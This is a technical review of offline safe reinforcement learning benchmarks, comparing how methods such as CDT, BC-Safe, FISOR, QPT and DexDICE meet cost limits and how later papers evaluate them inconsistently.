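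CDT does worst on tasks with random layouts. It is safe on three of the 12 Goal, Button and Push tasks, while BC-Safe is safe on 11. The lucky trajectories in these datasets are probably a cause. BC-Safe copies them along with many cautious ones, but CDT is given a target of high reward and low cost, which steers it towards the lucky ones. The original CDT paper did not include tasks with random layouts. It used five Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, and in the 2024 results CDT is safe on all five of these but on only 16 of the other 33 tasks.

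CPQ's count of 20 safe results is misleading, because the normalized reward is 0.05 or less in 14 of them. CPQ is safe on all nine driving tasks, but its normalized reward is negative on every one, probably because the car hardly moves. On the four Button tasks it is unsafe, with costs between 3.2 and 12.5 times the limit. BEAR-Lag is also safe on all nine driving tasks, but its normalized reward there never exceeds 0.11.

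An algorithm can sometimes achieve high reward safely. On HalfCheetahVelocity, CDT had a reward of 1.00 with almost no cost, while BCQ-Lag had a reward of 1.05 with a cost 18 times the limit.

### Why cost estimates cause trouble

Liu and colleagues blame the erratic results of the critic-based methods on errors in estimated cost. Reward estimates only have to rank actions correctly, so if the estimates for left and right are both 10 too high, the policy still picks the better one. Cost estimates have to be accurate in absolute terms because the algorithm compares them with a fixed limit. If the limit is 20 and the critic estimates a policy's cost at 18 when its true cost is 28, the penalty fades and the policy stays dangerous. If the estimate is 22 and the true cost is 12, the penalty keeps growing until the robot barely moves.

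Lee and colleagues made the same argument in 2022, which is why COptiDICE inflates its cost estimate. The inflation evidently wasn't enough, since COptiDICE still breaks the limit on 30 of the 38 tasks. The explanation fits the swings between unsafe and overly cautious behavior, but Liu and colleagues report only measured costs, so it can't be tested directly by comparing them with the estimates. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents a later method that doesn't need to evaluate policies offline.

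### The two versions of Circle

Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym each have four Circle tasks, with nearly the same rules. Liu and colleagues write that many methods struggle to stay safe in the Safety-Gymnasium tasks but can do so in the Bullet-Safety-Gym ones. They suggest that Safety-Gymnasium is harder because its episodes last longer and each step covers less simulated time.

OSRL's seven methods were safe somewhat more often on the four Circle tasks in Bullet-Safety-Gym (nine of 28 results) than on the four in Safety-Gymnasium (four of 28). BC-Safe, CDT and CPQ produced all 13 safe results, and the other four methods were never safe on a Circle task.

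The explanation is uncertain because the robots and thresholds also differ. Bullet-Safety-Gym's AntCircle has the same 500-step maximum as the Safety-Gymnasium versions, yet BC-Safe stays within the limit there, at 0.96. Changing only the episode length in one simulator would test the explanation, but Liu and colleagues report no such experiment.

### Thinned, truncated and noisy data

Liu and colleagues rank four qualities of a good algorithm, from most to least important: safety, reward, the ability to cope with incomplete data, and resistance to outliers. They test the last two with DSRL's filters on the Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks and report averages for each simulator.

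With fewer trajectories, most methods become more dangerous. BCQ-Lag and CPQ are especially sensitive, while CDT changes little.

Some of the truncated datasets, called "tempting", lack high-reward, low-cost trajectories. In Bullet-Safety-Gym, policies trained on them usually have higher costs and higher rewards. Policies trained on the "low-reward" datasets, which lack high-reward, high-cost trajectories, tend to be safer. A team could therefore make a policy safer by deleting high-reward, high-cost trajectories from the training data, without changing the algorithm.

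Several methods deteriorate sharply when 1%, 5% or 10% of the high-cost trajectories are turned into outliers. In Safety-Gymnasium, CPQ loses much of its reward and becomes more dangerous. CDT has an advantage in this test because it was designed with two defences against such outliers. One removes isolated trajectories with abnormal returns before training. The other makes the relabelled copies from several good trajectories near the best one, so a single false record does less harm.

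### Tuning with trial runs

The methods learn offline, but Liu and colleagues tuned them by running trained policies in the simulator. They first removed the cost limit and adjusted general settings, such as the learning rate, until each method could do the task. Next they set the limit to 40 and tuned the safety settings, such as the strength of the penalty. Finally they tuned the settings specific to each method. On real roads, this procedure would require test-driving cars with badly tuned policies, a risk that offline learning is supposed to avoid.

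They give two reasons: they wanted to measure the best each method can do, and nobody has yet settled how to tune offline methods without a simulator. The second is a fair point. A developer of an image classifier can compare settings on labelled pictures held back from training, but *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a policy can't be tested this way, because recordings don't show what would have happened after different actions. The hardest setting to choose is how closely the policy should follow the data, since that depends on knowing when to distrust the estimates.

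The 2024 scores are therefore closer to a best case than to what a team with only recordings should expect. Tuning can also change which method wins. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) compares methods by how many trained policies a team can try out, and CRR and BREMEN swap places in the ranking once that number reaches eight. Liu and colleagues don't report how many settings they tried for each method. Their threshold of 40 is also the loosest of the three in Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive, so settings that suit it may be too lax for a threshold of 10.

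*A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a compromise in which every method gets the same fixed number of trial episodes. Researchers first train policies with many different settings and score each one. They then simulate having to pick one policy after only a few trials. Applying this to the 2024 results would require scores for the settings that Liu and colleagues rejected, but they published scores only for the settings they chose.

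## How later research has used the suite

By 2026, DSRL's datasets were a common test for new methods in offline safe reinforcement learning. Between March and November of that year, five groups with no author from Carnegie Mellon published papers that use them. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026), from Singapore Management University, tests a method on all 38 tasks. Hu and colleagues, most of them at Chinese universities, also tested their method on all 38. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026), from Iowa State University, uses 15 tasks, plus five more as a final check. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), from the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, uses 26. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026), by a Korean team, relabels the data to study a different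 problem.

Citation counts and keyword searches are poor measures of how much later research has used the suite. Many authors cite it only as background. Searches for "DSRL" also return work on "diffusion steering via reinforcement learning", an unrelated method that has shared the abbreviation since 2025 and adjusts robot policies built on diffusion models.

All five groups use the DSRL data. OSRL serves mainly as a source of baselines. Hu and colleagues took their baseline code from the suite's authors, while Brahmanage and Kumar reprinted published scores for several older methods. None of the five papers names FSRL in its main text, although Seo and colleagues needed new recordings, which FSRL was built to produce. They trained four kinds of policy on each of six Safety-Gymnasium tasks and mixed the trajectories.

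### The same data, different tests

Researchers who share the data don't always share the rules for scoring.

| | Tasks | Cost limits | Seeds | Policy reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (2024) | 38 | 20, 40, 80 in Safety-Gymnasium; 10, 20, 40 elsewhere | 3 | Final |
| Brahmanage and Kumar | 38 | Same as above | 3 | Final |
| Haroon and Fleming | 15 | 20 for velocity tasks, 25 for navigation | 5 | Follows DSRL's protocol |
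| Hu and colleagues | 38 | 10 | 3 | Highest reward within the limit |
| Keswani and colleagues | 26 | 10 in Safety-Gymnasium, 5 elsewhere | 3 | No rule in the main text |

The limits of 10 and 5 come from FISOR, a method from 2024. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses a limit of 5, on Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks.

Scores under different cost limits can't be ranked together. A policy with an average cost return of 15 has a normalized cost of 0.75 at a limit of 20, 1.5 at a limit of 10 and 3 at a limit of 5, so the same driving counts as safe only at 20. Converting the scores back to raw costs doesn't solve the problem, because the limit also affects reward. A method held to a limit of 5 might have earned much more reward at a limit of 40.

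Scores can differ even when the cost limit is the same. On CarGoal2, CDT's normalized cost is 1.25 in the 2024 results, 3.53 in Hu and colleagues' table and 6.05 in Keswani and colleagues' table. The last two both use a limit of 10, so something else must differ, such as the targets given to CDT or which policy was reported.

The choice of which policy to report can greatly affect the results. Brahmanage and Kumar criticize the evaluation of LSPC, a 2025 method by Koirala and colleagues. Its developers trained for a million steps, tested the policy in the simulator every 20,000 steps and reported the best one. A team with only recorded data could not do this. Brahmanage and Kumar retrained LSPC for the benchmark's usual 100,000 or 200,000 steps and used the final policy, which was safe on 20 of the 38 tasks. When they followed the original procedure, LSPC was safe on 37. On PointCircle2,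 its cost fell from 4.18 times the limit to zero. Some of the improvement may come from the longer training, but choosing the best of 50 policies is bound to help.

Hu and colleagues' rule has a similar weakness. For each method, they report the configuration with the highest reward among those within the limit. Under this rule, BC-Safe is safe on 37 tasks, compared with 31 in the 2024 results, even though the limit is stricter.

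Brahmanage and Kumar follow the 2024 protocol closely, but their appendix prints a different formula for normalized cost:

(C_π − C_min) / (C_max − C_min)

The tables almost certainly don't use this formula, which would rescale a cost by the lowest and highest costs for the task, as DSRL does with rewards. The main text says that cost is relative to the threshold, and the tables place reprinted DSRL scores, as high as 18.21, beside the new ones. The formula looks like a mistake in the write-up, so the results can be compared with those from 2024.

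The scores for older methods in the other two papers need more caution. Hu and colleagues write that they ran the baselines themselves, with a cost limit of 10. Yet on the four Button tasks, all 24 of their numbers for BCQ-Lag, CPQ and COptiDICE are identical to the 2024 scores, which are averages over limits of 20, 40 and 80. For BCQ-Lag on CarButton1, they report a cost of 1.63 times the limit, while Keswani and colleagues report 6.68. But the two papers agree exactly for all three methods on CarGoal1 and CarGoal2. Hu and colleagues' baseline columns therefore seem to mix results from different limits.

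Some of the standard deviations in Keswani and colleagues' table were probably copied from results at the looser limits. On CarButton1, the standard deviations for CPQ, CDT, BCQ-Lag and COptiDICE match those in the 2024 results, though the averages don't. CPQ's cost, for example, is 40.06 ± 5.71 in their table and 9.66 ± 5.71 in the 2024 results. If the standard deviations were copied, they don't measure how much these methods vary at a limit of 10.

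### Methods that pass on every task

Two of the new methods are within the limit on all 38 tasks under their own protocols. The one by Brahmanage and Kumar, Budget-Conditioned Reachability, gives the policy a running cost budget:

1. Ignoring reward, a critic estimates the lowest future cost that any policy could achieve after each recorded action.
2. An action is permissible only if this lowest cost fits within the remaining budget.
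3. A standard offline algorithm then maximizes reward, using copies of the recorded steps paired with random budgets large enough to permit them.

The cost estimate doesn't depend on the policy in training, so there is no penalty to raise and lower as in a Lagrangian method.

The budget is harder to update when outcomes are random. Suppose a car with a budget of 20 takes a turning that adds no cost and is equally likely to lead to a quiet road, where the lowest possible future cost is 2, or a crowded one, where it is 18. The lowest expected cost is 10, which leaves 10 to spare. Ignoring discounting, the method adds this 10 to the lowest cost on whichever road the car reaches, so the new budget is 12 on the quiet road and 28 on the crowded one, which still averages 20. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that this rule keeps the expected cost within the limit, although the cost of a single trip may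 exceed it.

The published procedure for running a trained policy works differently, spreading the unused part of the limit over the remaining steps, so the proof doesn't directly cover the benchmark scores. The method is also sensitive to its settings. On BallRun, its normalized cost rises from 0.07 to 3.30 when one setting of the reward critic changes from 0.5 to 0.6.

The biggest gain over BC-Safe is in the MetaDrive driving tasks, where the average normalized reward is 0.69, against 0.18 for BC-Safe. The difference in Safety-Gymnasium is small, 0.38 against 0.34.

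QPT, the method by Hu and colleagues, builds on CDT. It keeps the transformer that imitates recorded actions and adds one critic for reward and one for cost. During training, the critics push the transformer towards actions with high estimated reward and low estimated cost. After training, the transformer generates actions for several pairs of reward and cost targets, and QPT picks the one with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost fits the target. This avoids the need in CDT to find a single good target by hand. On HopperVelocity, the critics raised the normalized reward from 0.54 to 0.88 and lowered the normalized cost from 0.65 to 0.45.

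Both methods satisfy the cost limit on the four Button tasks, but neither has really learned them. QPT's normalized rewards range from −0.33 to 0.13, and Budget-Conditioned Reachability's range from −0.20 to 0.12.

### Safety at every state

A limit on average cost allows some violations. FISOR, by Zheng and colleagues, has the stricter aim that the robot should never incur an avoidable cost. Its developers call a state feasible if some policy could avoid every future cost from there. A car that is 10 metres from a wall and needs 15 metres to stop is in an infeasible state, even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

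To estimate which states are feasible, FISOR gives each state a value h, which is −1 if the state has no cost and 25 if it has one. A critic then estimates

V(s) = min over policies of the highest h from state s onwards

If V(s) is zero or less, the state is feasible and the policy should maximize reward without leaving the feasible region. If V(s) is above zero, the policy should minimize the violation regardless of reward. The critic's estimates are still subject to distributional shift.

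DSRL's test can't verify this kind of safety because it uses only the average cost. With a cost limit of 10, FISOR has a normalized cost of 0.83 on CarGoal1, or an average cost return of about 8.3. This passes the test but doesn't show whether those costs were avoidable. Even a cost of zero would cover only the states the robot visited. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that their results measure average cost, not safety at every state.

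FOCAL uses the same idea of feasibility as FISOR but generates actions differently. FISOR's diffusion model needs several rounds of computation for each action, while FOCAL's network needs one. FOCAL generates several candidate actions, discards those its critic rates as unsafe and takes the one with the highest estimated reward. If the critic rates none as safe, FOCAL takes the one rated least dangerous. It also samples more cautiously near the edge of the feasible region. On the walking robot Walker2d, 1,000 steps took 1.43 seconds with FOCAL and about 18 with FISOR.

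FOCAL and FISOR both stay within the cost limit on all 26 tasks that Keswani and colleagues tested. FOCAL has a higher average reward than FISOR in Safety-Gymnasium (0.47 against 0.33) and Bullet-Safety-Gym (0.54 against 0.39), and the two are almost equal in MetaDrive. But those 26 exclude the five tasks on which FISOR exceeded the limit when Hu and colleagues tested it on all 38. The five are PointGoal1 and the four Circle tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, where FISOR's cost reached 12.8 times the limit. FOCAL may also exceed the limit on them.

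### Selecting better data

Haroon and Fleming changed the training data instead of the learning algorithm. They wanted a method for cases where nobody can write down a reliable cost function, but a person can still tell which of two short clips looks safer. It has four steps:

1. A network learns from pairs of clips to score states, so that the safer clip in each pair gets the higher total.
2. Each trajectory gets the average score of its states.
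3. A judge says whether each of 200 randomly chosen trajectories exceeded the cost limit. A statistical test uses the answers to set a minimum score.
4. Behaviour cloning copies the trajectories above that score.

The test is meant to certify that at most a quarter of the selected trajectories are unsafe. Suppose there are 1,000 trajectories and the test starts with the 150 that score highest. About 30 of the 200 judged trajectories should be among them. If more than a quarter of the 150 were unsafe, the chance of finding four or fewer unsafe ones among the 30 would be at most 7%. Haroon and Fleming allow 10%, so the selection is certified if four or fewer are unsafe. It is not certified with five, because the chance of finding five or fewer could be as high as 16%. After each success the test moves to a larger selection, and it stops at the first failure. If the first selection fails, the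 procedure returns a cautious selection without a certificate.

The certificate applies to the data, not to the policy. It also depends on the judge, which in these experiments was the simulator's own cost function. How well the method works with human judgments is still unknown.

The experiments cover five velocity tasks with a cost limit of 20 and ten Goal, Button and Circle tasks with a cost limit of 25, each with five seeds. The new method and BC-Safe both stayed within the limit on 12 of the 15 tasks and failed on PointButton2, PointCircle2 and SwimmerVelocity, but BC-Safe requires knowing whether each trajectory's cost exceeded the limit. With matching cost limits, CDT was safe on five tasks, CPQ on four and COptiDICE on two.

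CDT's failures are striking because its main attraction is letting users set the cost target after training. On all eight Goal and Button tasks, it exceeded the limit at every target Haroon and Fleming tried, down to a fifth of the limit. Lowering the target barely changed the robot's behavior. Even with the safest target for each task, CDT stayed within the limit on only seven of the 15 tasks.

Haroon and Fleming retrained CDT on selected trajectories from the four tasks that received a certificate: HalfCheetahVelocity, Walker2dVelocity, CarGoal1 and PointGoal1. They used three selections per task and three seeds, and all 36 runs were safe. When trained on the full data, CDT had exceeded the limit by nearly 50% on the two Goal tasks. This is good evidence that unsafe trajectories cause much of CDT's trouble staying within the limit, but it covers only two of the eight Goal and Button tasks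 because the other six didn't receive a certificate.

The selected trajectories have to be mostly safe. When Haroon and Fleming allowed up to 40% of them to be unsafe, simple cloning was still safe on 22 of 24 selections, but on every navigation task CDT broke the limit with at least one selection. Cloning averages over what it copies, so a minority of bad examples has limited influence. CDT's high reward target draws it towards the unsafe trajectories, and probably towards lucky ones too.

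To avoid discarding a whole trajectory because of one bad stretch, Haroon and Fleming also tested a version of BC-Safe that keeps or drops short segments. It was safe on only two of the 15 tasks, even with full cost labels. They argue that avoiding a hazard takes a sequence of coordinated actions, which selecting segments breaks up.

Training on mostly or entirely safe trajectories does not guarantee a safe policy. On SwimmerVelocity, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, but the policy's average cost was 59 against a limit of 20. BC-Safe trains only on safe trajectories and still fails on three tasks. Across all 15 tasks, Haroon and Fleming's estimated upper bounds on the share of episodes that exceed the limit are 22% for their method, 24% for BC-Safe and 63% for cloning all trajectories.

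### Learning from a safe driver and a fast one

Seo and colleagues study a learner that sees neither rewards nor costs. It has ten demonstrations from a safe but possibly slow expert, ten from a fast but possibly reckless one, and a large set of unlabelled trajectories. Their method, DexDICE, imitates the fast expert but tries to use only actions that the safe expert might take in the same situation. It can still choose a fast route that the safe expert used only occasionally, because it doesn't copy how often the safe expert takes each action.

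Seo and colleagues sorted DSRL's trajectories by reward and cost, selected ten high-reward and ten safe ones for each task, and hid the reward and cost values from the learner. DexDICE stayed within the cost limit on 31 of the 38 resulting datasets. DemoDICE-S, a similar method, did so on 32 but earned less reward on average in all three simulators. DemoDICE-S closely imitates the safe expert's overall behaviour, including its slowness.

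BC-Safe was also safe on 31 of 38 tasks in the 2024 results, but the match is a coincidence. BC-Safe was given the cost of every trajectory and could copy all the safe ones, while DexDICE had 20 labelled examples. Seo and colleagues also used more seeds (five) and more episodes per policy (50) than the 2024 tests did. Their main comparison on the simulated tasks doesn't include BC-Safe.

Another test compared DexDICE with BC-Safe on a real wheeled robot. The training data were 114 recordings of a person steering the robot around two obstacles. DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials, took 16.9 seconds on average and never came too close to an obstacle. BC-Safe succeeded in eight trials, took 36 seconds and was too close for 3.8% of the time. Ten trials are too few to establish a difference in success rates, but the gap in speed is large.
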